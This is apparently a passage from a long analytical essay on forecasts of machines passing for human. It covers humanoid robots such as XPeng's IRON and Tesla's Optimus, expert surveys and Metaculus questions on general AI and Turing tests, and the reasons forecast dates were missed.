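On 5 November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented its humanoid robot IRON, which walked down a stage in Guangzhou like a fashion model. Many people online insisted that it was a woman in disguise, according to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*. The next morning the company's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a video of the machinery inside. That evening, with the robot running on stage, his staff cut open the covering of its leg. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* puts the cutting a day earlier, during the presentation. Gordon (2025),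 in *China’s robots—from ‘factory brains’ to vacuums that can pick up your socks*, quotes He Xiaopeng asking the audience, "It is absolutely a real robot, right?" Some sceptics replied that the suit must contain a person with a prosthetic leg.

IRON did fool people, who mistook it for a woman in a robot costume. They did not mistake it for a woman without a costume, and a writer at TechRadar thought no one would. A costume would explain the blank face and artificial skin, so the walk was the main evidence, and IRON walked very well. The participants who thought a woman was only pretending to be Cleverbot had made a similar mistake.

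Nobody counted the doubters, and most of them saw IRON on a screen, where they could not approach or touch it. The deception also depended on one skill, moving smoothly. Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly* said IRON would not be folding laundry any time soon.

By 2026 people were also mistaking a human for a robot. The Daily Dot's *'I Am Real Human'* (2026) describes Dalaotian, a Chinese performer who dresses and moves like a robot and leaves passers-by unsure whether she is human. But CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* (2026) reports that an actual humanoid robot stopped pedestrians in their tracks when it walked through Manhattan in October 2026, which suggests that it did not pass for human.

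### Optimus, which people would have to poke

Two weeks before IRON's debut, Elon Musk made a similar claim for Optimus, the humanoid robot his company Tesla is developing. Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk hints at Optimus V3 unveiling date, describes its core features* quotes him telling investors that the next version, V3, would seem like "a person in a robot suit", and that people would need to poke it to believe it was a robot. The suit was a joke about Tesla's first announcement of the robot in 2021, when a dancer in a costume played it. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on artificial intelligence, went further on an earnings call and said that people could easily mistake the robot for a human, though TechRadar's writer struggled to imagine how.

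Tesla planned to unveil V3 in the first quarter of 2026. It then moved the date to July or August, and later suggested that a video might come first. In December, 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026) reported that the robot was eight months late and that Musk had still given shareholders no date for it. Until Tesla lets people see and touch V3, nobody can judge Musk's claim about how real it would seem.

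His production forecasts are easier to check, and the one for 2025 was wrong by a wide margin. The Chinese columnist 尝鲜派 (2026), in *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？*, recalls that in January 2025 Musk predicted 10,000 robots that year. In January 2026 Musk admitted that none was doing useful work in a factory. Tesla began production in Fremont, California, only in October 2026. It called these the first "production-quality" robots it had built, in an announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026).

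Musk's new target is 20,000 robots a week, enough to build the 10,000 in half a week. He expects reaching that rate to take at least another year. According to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026), he expects both large-scale production and the first deliveries to customers outside Tesla around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, attributes the delay to problems with hands, durability and artificial intelligence, and notes that XPeng and the American company Boston Dynamics face the same obstacles.

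### What a humanlike body needs

Muscles are soft, quiet, quick and strong, and engineers have not found one actuator that is all four. Repliee's air-powered actuators moved smoothly and quietly, but they needed a compressor the size of a refrigerator, so the android stayed on its stool. They were also too slow for eye movements. For the next version, Ishiguro planned to use small electric motors, which would be faster but noisier. Even on Geminoid HI-1, large movements such as waving an arm did not look natural.

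Most walking robots use electric motors. Liu, John and Dahiya (2025), in *Cognizant and Socially Aware Robotics*, explain that these motors are usually stiff, and that designers have to trade precision against range of movement. Researchers have made soft artificial muscles, but can't yet control them quickly while using little power.

The difficulty is greatest in the hand, where many small actuators have to fit into very little space. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla has largely settled the design of the rest of Optimus, which has about 10,000 parts, but still struggles with the gears, structure and lifespan of its hands. In an interview that October, described in Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*, Musk called hands "shockingly difficult" and gave the example of driving a small screw into wood, which takes both force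 and precision. He also said that Chinese limits on exports of magnets for motors had delayed Tesla by two or three months and left it with "robots with no arms".

**Touch.** According to Liu and colleagues, human skin contains between 100,000 and 400,000 receptors for pressure and vibration, plus others for temperature and pain. No humanoid robot has nearly that many sensors. Adding more would produce more data, and sending it all to a central computer would overload the connections and delay the robot's response. In people, much of the processing happens locally. The knee reflex, for example, runs through the spinal cord rather than the brain. Liu and colleagues expect that robots will similarly need small processors built into their skin.

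The sensors also have to last. Musk said it was hard to make ones that flex like skin and don't break after a few thousand cycles. A hand that grips something every ten seconds makes 2,880 grips in an eight-hour shift, so a sensor that breaks after a few thousand could fail within days, and it wouldn't heal as human skin does.

**Power.** Repliee drew its air and computing from equipment outside its body, but a robot that walks has to carry its own power supply. Liu and colleagues expect this to be mainly batteries. They report that a single 3D-printed hand uses about 10 watts, mostly for its actuators, and that whole robots use anywhere from tens of watts to kilowatts. Skin full of sensors would add to this. Bigger batteries also add weight, which requires stronger motors that use more power.

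Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* explains that the vast amount of video from Tesla's cars can't replace experience of grasping, lifting and turning objects. Language models could learn from the internet, but nobody has a comparable record of physical contact. Tesla plans to create one by building 10,000 to 20,000 robots and making them practise in a programme it calls Optimus Academy.

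These problems make one another worse. Robots need practice to become skilful, practice wears out their hands, and Tesla can't improve the hands without learning how they fail in use. A developer can copy a language model in minutes and run thousands of conversations at once, but every hour of robot practice uses up an hour of a robot's working life.

### Rodney Brooks and the case for the human shape

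Rodney Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and once directed the artificial-intelligence laboratory at MIT. A columnist in Gulf Today quotes him as writing that it is "pure fantasy thinking" to believe humanoid robots will be able to do whatever people do "any time within decades".

Brooks's main argument is that robots still can't handle objects well. After decades of research, most industrial robots still use pincers or suction cups because nobody has reproduced the human sense of touch. He also considers walking robots dangerous. Human legs are springy and almost walk by themselves, while a robot needs powerful motors to keep its heavy metal body from falling. He also thinks people judge what a robot can do by how it looks. A Roomba looks as if it can only clean floors, which is true, but a human shape leads people to expect that a robot can do what a human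 does.

Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson warns that although videos of robots folding clothes look impressive, the task needs only moderate precision and a mistake hurts nobody. Musk similarly called any complicated-looking robot demonstration "canned" in 2026.

Brett Adcock, the head of the humanoid robot company Figure, makes the usual argument for humanoid robots, that homes and workplaces are built for human bodies. He argues that the industry could make either millions of different robots for different tasks or one humanoid that does them all. Neither Figure nor Tesla replied when the columnist asked them about Brooks's criticism.

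Adcock's argument is a good reason to want such a robot, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the hands soon. Musk has conceded a great deal to Brooks about the hands since the column appeared, and they now disagree mainly about whether the remaining work will take one year or several decades. Both sides have money at stake, since Brooks's current company makes robots for warehouses and factories.

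They are not arguing about passing for human, however. Figure's plan calls for a screen instead of a face, and a robot that stacks shelves doesn't need pores or eyelashes. The Irish Times did report that Kokoro received many requests for android receptionists and museum guides, and that a bank had asked for 200 remotely controlled tellers for war zones, far more than the company could make. But investors have put billions of dollars into robots that do physical work, and if those succeed, they would provide the hands and legs for an android but not the face or skin.

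### Where things stood at the end of 2026

No robot appears to have passed for human in a published test lasting longer than Ishiguro's two seconds, and nobody appears to have held a Total Turing Test. Robots can walk well enough to make people suspect there is a person inside, and language models could supply the conversation, but no machine on sale combines the two with a convincing face and skin. Tesla was building Optimus robots but had not disclosed how many, and V3 had not appeared. Motor1's *Tesla Could Soon Start Taking Orders For Its Humanoid Robot* reports that Musk, when asked in November, said the public would not be able to order one the following month.

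The table scores the dated forecasts about bodies, together with two undated ones that set a clear standard.

| Forecaster | Made | For | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishiguro | 2005 | No date | An android can pass for 5 to 10 seconds, or perhaps 10 minutes in a chosen situation | Two seconds shown, the rest untested |
| Kurzweil | About 2005 | 2029 | Engineers can build fully humanlike androids | Not yet due |
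| Ishiguro | 2006 | About 2036 | There might be sophisticated androids for specialised uses | Not yet due, and "might" makes it hard to fail |
| Brooks | By January 2025 | Not before 2048 | A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Stands unless someone builds one sooner |
| Musk | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Tesla makes 10,000 Optimus robots | Missed |
| Musk | October 2025 | No date, but Tesla planned to unveil V3 by March 2026 | People have to poke Optimus V3 to believe it is a robot | Unscorable until V3 appears, and the unveiling is at least eight months late |
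| Musk | October 2026 | Late 2027 | Tesla delivers Optimus to outside customers | Not yet due |

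## Expert surveys, forecasting platforms and collections of past predictions

Ishiguro, Brooks and Musk each made their forecasts about robots separately. Surveys and forecasting websites combine the answers of dozens to thousands of people, which should cancel out some individual quirks. Researchers have also collected published predictions to look for habits that forecasters share. Most of these sources give dates for human-level artificial intelligence, and few give a date for a machine that passes for human in a chat, so comparing them with the text tests of 2025 takes some care.

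### What experts expected in 1972 and 2016

In a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) describes the earliest expert survey he knew of. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field said when they expected computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The 27% were wrong, since no such machine existed in 1992. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022, at about 2014 if the answers in that range were evenly spread.

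Muehlhauser knew of no similar survey until 2005. The later ones often asked about human-level intelligence too, which is hard to score.

Katja Grace's 2016 survey largely avoided that problem by asking experts about 32 specific milestones. For some milestones, they gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and for others, the chance of success by a fixed year, such as 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the experts' median dates with what had happened and concluded that overall they had got the pace "just right".

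That is a better record than most individual forecasters have, but Asterisk warns that deciding when a machine reached a milestone is difficult and subjective. Errors can also cancel out. Experts whose dates were five years too early for half the milestones and five years too late for the rest would look well calibrated overall, even if conversation was among their worst misses.

### How general the early optimism was

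Muehlhauser asked whether the AI field's past over-optimism was a reason to discount its current forecasts. He found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerated it. In 1960, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man could do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough physical work and in services that depend on face-to-face contact. Machines could not do all human work by 1980, but Simon was not clearly predicting that they would be able to take a person's place in social situations.

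Another famous forecast may not be genuine. In 1970 Life magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence within eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also misnamed Alan Turing as Ronald, and other people the reporter had interviewed complained of invented quotations.

Some early forecasts were indeed optimistic. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. If both forecasts referred to much the same event, his date slipped by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970, and the wait grew from sixteen years to twenty-four. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, was more careful. In 1978 he was reported as saying that domestic robots were anywhere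 from five to 500 years away.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Hans Moravec. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which companies could sell without claiming they were as intelligent as a person.

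A collection of predicted dates also leaves out people who declined to give one. Most early papers in the field contain no forecast of human-level intelligence, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within "the next decade or two". He was right, but his remark contains no predicted date to plot on a graph.

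### Twenty years away, according to almost anyone

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, found the predictions by searching the literature. Only 95 gave a date for a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's.

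To compare these predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median of a group's answers. If someone had predicted only superhuman or slightly subhuman machines, he used that date unadjusted. This method makes the predictions easy to plot but discards much of their detail. For instance, Kurzweil's 1990 range of 2020 to 2070 for the Turing test would become 2045, as if he had predicted that specific year.

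The dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figures weak evidence of a preference for this range. They suggest that forecasters may like it because it makes their work seem relevant without letting anyone prove them wrong during their careers.

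Armstrong and Sotala also conclude that the experts added nothing, since their horizons were so similar to those of non-experts. The samples are too small to support much confidence in that conclusion. Even if the samples were random, the true share of predictions in the popular range could be about 15 percentage points higher among experts than among non-experts, or about 26 points lower. As they acknowledge, experts could also be more accurate while having the same typical horizon.

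Their comparison with failed predictions is weaker still. Fifteen of the predictions had already passed their dates, and these had a similar spread of horizons. But nobody had built a human-level machine by 2012, so all fifteen had failed, and there were no successful predictions to compare them with. The failed group was also bound to contain few long horizons, since a fifty-year forecast could have failed by then only if it was made before 1962.

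Muehlhauser raised a further problem with a later version of the collection, which had 65 forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who got to know one another in the 1990s, many through the same mailing lists, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together, these groups made up about 70% of the total. People who talk to one another may adopt one another's dates, so a popular horizon could reflect a few conversations rather than a habit of forecasters in general. Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the collection, which seems right.

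### Whether forecasters expect to live to see it

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, named another suspected habit the Maes-Garreau law. The law is that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen in that window. The data therefore give little support to Kelly's law.

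A looser version, that forecasters expect to see the event in their lifetimes, is more plausible, but they could expect this without wishing to escape death. Minsky was 33 when he wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Anyone that age who predicts an event 16 to 25 years ahead will name a date before they turn 60. Turing's date of 2000 fits less well, since he would have turned 88 that year.

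### The four conditions for "weakly general AI"

Forecasting websites avoid some of the weaknesses of collections of past predictions. Users all answer the same question and can revise their answers. Metaculus also scores users on accuracy, which gives them a reason to keep their forecasts up to date.

In January 2020 Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which has since attracted about 1,800 forecasters. The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four conditions that a single system must meet:

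- It can reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- It scores at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It does as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must work from images of the pages and have fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
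- It learns to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be more than four specialised programs in one package. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example. Its developers can settle the question with a public demonstration or a credible statement that the system meets the conditions. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

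The median answer therefore covers more than conversation. A machine could pass for human and still fail to meet the conditions because it had never played the game. But many forecasters thought conversation was the hardest part. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, argues that conversation is the only condition with an opponent. Unlike an exam paper, a judge who finds a weak point can keep asking about it.

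The post described the 2018 final as a guide to what the medal would require. With only four judges, a program had to fool two of them to win silver. A machine that was indistinguishable from the humans would be chosen by at least two judges only about 69% of the time. ELIZA would do so nearly a quarter of the time if it kept the 23% win rate it had in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Because one successful final would prove little, the word "reliably" matters a great deal.

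At the time of the post, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the conditions by July 2024. The post's author found this hard to imagine, because an inexperienced judge could usually expose a chatbot in two minutes. In the comments, the author concluded that OpenAI was unlikely to release GPT-5 before September 2024, and it came out in August 2025. Commenters on *Is weakly general AI already possible?* also thought the medal was beyond GPT-4. One pointed out that the model was bad at most board games, and that a judge could test this by typing moves.

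Such objections depend on the judge setting out to find a machine's weaknesses. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have since won more than half of their games in Jones and Bergen's experiments, but the judges were ordinary people, so it is unclear whether either model could win the medal.

The same uncertainty affects the site's other questions about the medal. In Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60%. The question had closed by December 2024 and was awaiting a decision. Another question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, had only five forecasters, whose median date was July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous, which is sensible because the contest is no longer held.

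### A median that moved away and came back

Forecasters on Metaculus have moved their estimated date for weakly general AI by decades. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median was 2050 in early 2020 and October 2042 about a year before the article appeared. It then moved nearly seventeen years closer as language models improved.

| When forecasters gave it | Median date | Time still to wait |
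|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | About 30 years |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | About 20 years |
| 2023 | January 2026 | Under 3 years |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

January 2026 passed without a system that settled the question, so the median of 2023 was too early, at least on the evidence so far. By then the date was moving away again. Metaculus showed 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, and the median was 492 days later by 26 July 2026, after only 329 days:

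492 days ÷ 329 days ≈ 1.5 days of slippage for each day that passed

At that pace the date would never arrive, because the expected wait for the machine grew by five months over eleven months. The median moved 181 days later in the first two months, about three days for each day that passed. After that it moved only slightly faster than the calendar.

The best evidence of machines passing short text tests appeared in these same months, but the forecast dates still slipped. Forecasters may have become more doubtful about the game, the judges or the chance that any company would bother to demonstrate all four abilities. The factors that users had listed by October 2025 do little to explain the change, and none concerned conversation. The two with the most votes were a war over Taiwan and, presumably as a joke, an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. Others included delays in connecting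 data centres to the electricity grid and the reliability of AI agents over long tasks.

Metaculus then moved its median earlier, to 3 September 2027 as of late October 2026, 355 days earlier than in July. Over the whole period from August 2025, the date had slipped by only 137 days in 421, or about a third of a day per day. If it kept slipping at that rate, the calendar would catch up with it in early 2028, whereas the trend as of July implied that it never would.

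In the October forecast, forecasters also gave a 25% chance that the date would be before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. This can make sense because the question resolves to the day when developers first publicly described a qualifying system, even if the decision to accept it comes later. A forecaster who thinks an existing model already meets the conditions should therefore name a past date. Others may not have updated their answers.

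### Two hours with expert judges

A separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), covers the kind of test Kapor had in mind when he bet against Kurzweil. The conversation must last at least two hours. The judges and human witnesses must all be experts on current AI and how it fails, and the witnesses do their best to show that they are human.

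The passing mark is low for such a demanding test. At least half of the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses, so with five witnesses, a machine could come last with half of the judges and still pass. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group that used a similar test to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), raised the 20% to a third and required the machine to match one of the top 5% of humans, with access to experts. The group conceded that judges might still be able to identify a system as a machine long after it had become highly capable and economically valuable.

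The Metaculus question opened in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Its median forecast was 4 December 2028 in February 2025 and 10 May 2029 in October. The forecast date moved 157 days later over 237 days, so the expected wait still shortened by 80 days. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market that also asks about a demanding Turing test, lists a Metaculus median of July 2028 from the day the market opened. The three medians differ by less than a year, much less than the forecast for weakly general AI has swung, although only about 175 people had answered.

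In the same month, October 2025, Metaculus forecasters still put the chance that a machine would pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030 at 85%. The median date of May 2029 for the expert test implies a chance of just over 50% before 2030. The pass mark can't explain the gap, because the bet has stricter ranking rules. One likely reason is that a committee chooses the bet's judges and may not pick experts. Another is that the bet's terms include a final session in 2029, whereas nobody has promised to organise the expert test. Even if a machine were good enough in 2028, the expert-test question could stay open because nobody had recruited judges. The questions also attracted different numbers of forecasters, 525 for the bet and 175 for the expert test.

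A two-hour test is also one of the conditions for Metaculus's stronger question about general AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its wording, explains that participants can send images and audio as well as text. The Metaculus median was June 2033 in October 2025 and February 2033 the following June, and then fell to November 2030 by October 2026. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the date for this harder goal moved four months earlier while the date for weakly general AI moved eight months later, so whatever worried forecasters about the weaker question apparently didn't make them more pessimistic about AI in general.

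Some users thought a machine would pass the test at silver-medal level shortly before AGI arrived. In October 2025, a group of 41 forecasters expected AGI about 16 months after such a pass. That is hard to reconcile with the gap of more than five years between the site's two main medians at the time, though the groups of forecasters were not the same.

### Who was too early for the short text tests, and who was too late

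The short text tests of 2025 can show that a forecast of general intelligence was too early, but not that it was too late. Anyone who expected a machine with the full intelligence of an adult by 1992 must also have expected it to manage a five-minute chat by then, and was too early on both. Someone who expected general intelligence in 2050 could have thought that machines would chat convincingly long before then, and may have been right.

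| Forecast | Date | Compared with short text tests in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1962 | 1978 | Too early by 47 years |
| Most optimistic 27% of the 1972 survey | By 1992 | Too early by at least 33 years |
| Median of the 1972 survey | About 2014 | Too early by about 11 years |
| Most cautious 42% of the 1972 survey | After 2022 | Not too early, possibly too late |
| Metaculus, early 2020 | 2050 | Probably too late |
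| Metaculus, about 2022 | October 2042 | Probably too late |
| Metaculus, 2023 | January 2026 | Close, but too early for its own question so far |

The 2020 forecast of 2050 was probably too late, even allowing for the question's three other conditions. None of those seemed likely to take thirty years, and people who discussed the question in 2023 thought conversation was the hardest of the four. If the 2020 forecasters agreed, their date was largely a forecast about the Turing test. The silver medal demands more than a five-minute chat with a volunteer, but that is unlikely to explain a 25-year difference. The same crowd brought its date forward by nearly seventeen years in about a year, which suggests that better language models surprised it.

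## Why dates were missed, and what that shows about extrapolating trends

The optimists in the 1972 survey gave dates that were too early, and the Metaculus users who put weakly general AI in 2050 gave one that was too late, so too much optimism can't explain both errors. The missed and disputed dates have six likely causes, none of which explains every case.

| Proposed cause | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
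|---|---|---|
| A sound hardware trend joined to a guessed requirement | Turing on storage, Kurzweil, Pearson | Epstein's date of 1970, Musk's 10,000 robots |
| Success in seconds or minutes stretched to hours | Epstein and ELIZA, Ishiguro's ten-minute estimate | GPT-5 and Llama, which still did well at 15 minutes |
| An event too vague to score | Pearson's conscious computer, "human-level AI" by 2025 | Hall's cleaning robot, which had a clear definition and was still late |
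| A bar raised after a machine met it | Chess | Kurzweil and Kapor, who wrote their rules in 2002 |
| A test nobody runs | The Kurzweil–Kapor bet, the Total Turing Test | The Dartmouth contest of 2000, which machines entered and failed |
| Publicity and press distortion | The Sun on sex robots, Life magazine on Minsky | Turing, who published his own calculations |

Forecasters get the date wrong when they guess what a machine would need to pass for human, or extrapolate too far from a past success. Vague wording, stricter standards, missing tests and bad reporting mostly affect how people judge the forecast, or whom they blame for it.

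### A measured trend and a guessed requirement

Turing, Kurzweil and Pearson were right to expect much more powerful computers. Moore's law held for more than fifty years, as The Indian Express notes in *How do you measure an AI boom*. But the three had far less reason to think they knew how much computing power a machine would need to pass for human.

The cost of a wrong guess is easy to calculate. Suppose that capacity doubles every *d* years, and that the job needs *k* times as much capacity as the forecaster assumed. Capacity then has to double another log₂(*k*) times, so the forecast is too early by:

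*d* × log₂(*k*) years

| True requirement ÷ guess (*k*) | Extra doublings | Error if capacity doubles every 1.5 years | Error if it doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 5 years | 7 years |
| 1,600 | 10.6 | 16 years | 21 years |
| 6,500 | 12.7 | 19 years | 25 years |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 30 years | 40 years |

Llama's parameters take up about 6,500 times the storage that Turing thought the imitation game would need, or 1,600 times if engineers store them less precisely. If the game had needed as much storage as the highest estimate he cited for the brain, the multiple would have been a million. With exponential growth, even a millionfold error delays the date by only a few decades. But the estimates of the brain's capacity that Turing cited differed by a factor of 100,000, which is enough to spread the date over 25 to 33 years.

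Adding 25 years to Turing's date of 2000 gives 2025, the year Jones and Bergen released their three-party results. The match is partly luck, because Turing settled on fifty years before he calculated anything about storage. He did not get 2000 by working out when computers would have enough. Home computers had discs of 10⁹ bits by the early 1990s, and adding 25 years to that gives a date in the 2010s. The multiple is also uncertain, since a smaller model than Llama might have done as well.

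Developers had enough storage long before they had fast enough processors, enough digital text and a good method for training large networks on it. One-terabyte hard discs, big enough for all of Llama's parameters, went on sale in 2007, seventeen years before Meta released the model. The formula gives the delay from underestimating one requirement, but it can't show whether the forecaster has overlooked another.

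A wrong doubling time causes a different error, which grows with the number of doublings still to come. A doubling time of 18 months instead of ten would make Kurzweil's hardware date eight years too early, even if he was right about the brain.

Later forecasters used more careful versions of the same method. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast called Bio Anchors, which compared the computing power available for training AI with several estimates based on brains and evolution. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which has examined how her forecast turned out, warns that one wrong parameter can ruin this kind of project. It also considers whether social pressure affected her numbers, because she later revised them in the same direction as opinion around her. Cotra attributed the change largely to further thought and discussion.

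Other missed dates involved no such calculation. Epstein expected a program to pass by 1970 because ELIZA had charmed him. Musk predicted 10,000 robots within the year, too short a time for exponential growth in computing to matter much.

### From minutes to hours

Epstein wrongly assumed that a program that could hold a good short conversation was nearly able to hold a good long one. ELIZA worked only while he talked like a patient, and a longer conversation gave him more chances to change the subject.

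A small risk of detection adds up quickly. If a machine has a 10% chance of being detected in each five minutes of conversation, it has a 73% chance of going undetected for fifteen minutes but only an 8% chance for two hours. In practice, the risk could fall over time if interrogators run out of ideas, or rise if they begin to compare answers given an hour apart.

For text, Jones and Bergen's games are the best evidence on what extra time does. Against Prolific participants, Llama won 65% of the shorter games and 56% of the fifteen-minute ones. If that drop was real and continued at the same proportional rate, Llama would win only about 12% of two-hour games. If the drop was due to chance, Llama might still win more than half of them. These results are therefore compatible with either Kurzweil or Kapor winning their bet.

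There is even less evidence on androids. Ishiguro's android passed for human for two seconds, and he estimated that one could pass for up to ten minutes in a carefully chosen situation, which is 300 times as long. A two-hour chat is only 24 times as long as a five-minute one. Both steps involve more than duration. For example, a visitor who stays for ten minutes will probably speak to the android or touch it.

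### Vague events, raised bars and tests that nobody runs

Vague wording lets a forecaster avoid admitting that anything went wrong. Almost nothing could refute Pearson's 2015 forecast, for example, because he said only that a conscious computer "could" exist. But vagueness doesn't cause the delays themselves, since Hall defined his cleaning robot precisely and it was still late.

People in the field often complain that critics demand a harder test whenever a machine passes the current one, and chess is the best example. According to histories that Muehlhauser quotes, some early researchers believed that whatever made someone a great chess player was also central to human thought. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took forty, and by then few people regarded the victory as a sign of general intelligence.

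Even so, they had a good reason to change their minds. Chess programs had shown that a machine could win by searching through enormous numbers of moves, with little of a grandmaster's other mental abilities. People who had used chess as a stand-in for intelligence learned that it was a poor one. Critics can fairly call the Turing test a poor stand-in too, if they explain what the recent results taught them.

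Many critics of the recent results held a stricter standard from the start, so they have no need to change their minds. In 1991, Harnad wanted bodily abilities tested. Kurzweil was already dismissing short interviews with unsophisticated judges in 1999, and he and Kapor settled on two-hour conversations in 2002. Shieber rejected the claim that Eugene Goostman had passed in 2014, before any language model had done well. Metaculus posted its question about expert judges in July 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

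The best way to tell whether a critic has raised the standard for passing is to check when they first wrote it down. The accusation is fair if the critic accepted a five-minute test with ordinary judges before 2025 and rejected it only after GPT-4.5 did well, but none of the critics named here clearly did that. Enthusiasts can also lower the standard, as Warwick and Shah did when they treated Turing's 30% forecast as a pass mark.

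Nobody has held the test for several of the stricter standards, and the time and money required are a poor excuse. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules call for at least three trials of 24 hours of conversation each, or 72 hours in total. Jones and Bergen paid participants to play 396 longer games, which took 99 hours.

A lack of incentive is more likely. Kapor has no reason to call an early session, and Kurzweil would have to find the money for one. Academic researchers would learn little from a trial with only three judges, and they can publish more convincing results from hundreds of short games. Companies that sell chatbots mostly want their products to disclose that they are machines. A forecast can therefore remain open for years after a machine becomes good enough to pass.

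Journalists have also reported forecasts that nobody made, which were later counted as failures. The 1970 Life article that attributed an eight-year forecast to Minsky was about a Stanford robot called Shakey. According to Muehlhauser, the article claimed that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth and decide for itself to lay bridges over crevices. The real Shakey had trouble with straight corridors. A reader who believed the article's description would have found the forecast reasonable.

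Publicity can affect what forecasters say as well as how others report it. Pearson gave some of his best-known dates in work for a film promotion and a sex-toy retailer, and Musk gives his to investors. But neither publicity nor bad reporting can explain Turing's forecast or Hall's bet, which each man wrote down himself.

### Why conversation came before hands

In 2009 Hall expected robot housemaids before machines that could write literature. He had the order backwards, and could have taken warning from what is now known as Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

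Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing, grasping and walking for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people do them without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is much newer. It seems hard to people because they are not very good at it, which also makes it easier for a machine to match them.

I. J. Good had reasoned similarly in 1962. As Muehlhauser recounts, Good thought the main problem was probably to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, one totally unable to play draughts. A machine as capable as a baby would cost many times more, but getting from there to "the baby Newton" would cost only a little extra. A forecaster can correctly identify the hard part and still misjudge how long it will take. Good was probably right that the lizard was a large part of the problem, yet he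 guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science in 1978.

Moravec's paradox has held up well for physical skills. Robots still struggle to drive a small screw into wood, while language models can pass difficult written examinations. The paradox's evolutionary explanation works less well for conversation and faces. Conversation is recent in evolutionary terms, so it should have been easy for machines, but they took about 75 years from Turing's paper to manage even five minutes of it. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, yet computers can now produce images of faces that people accept as real at least as often as genuine photographs.

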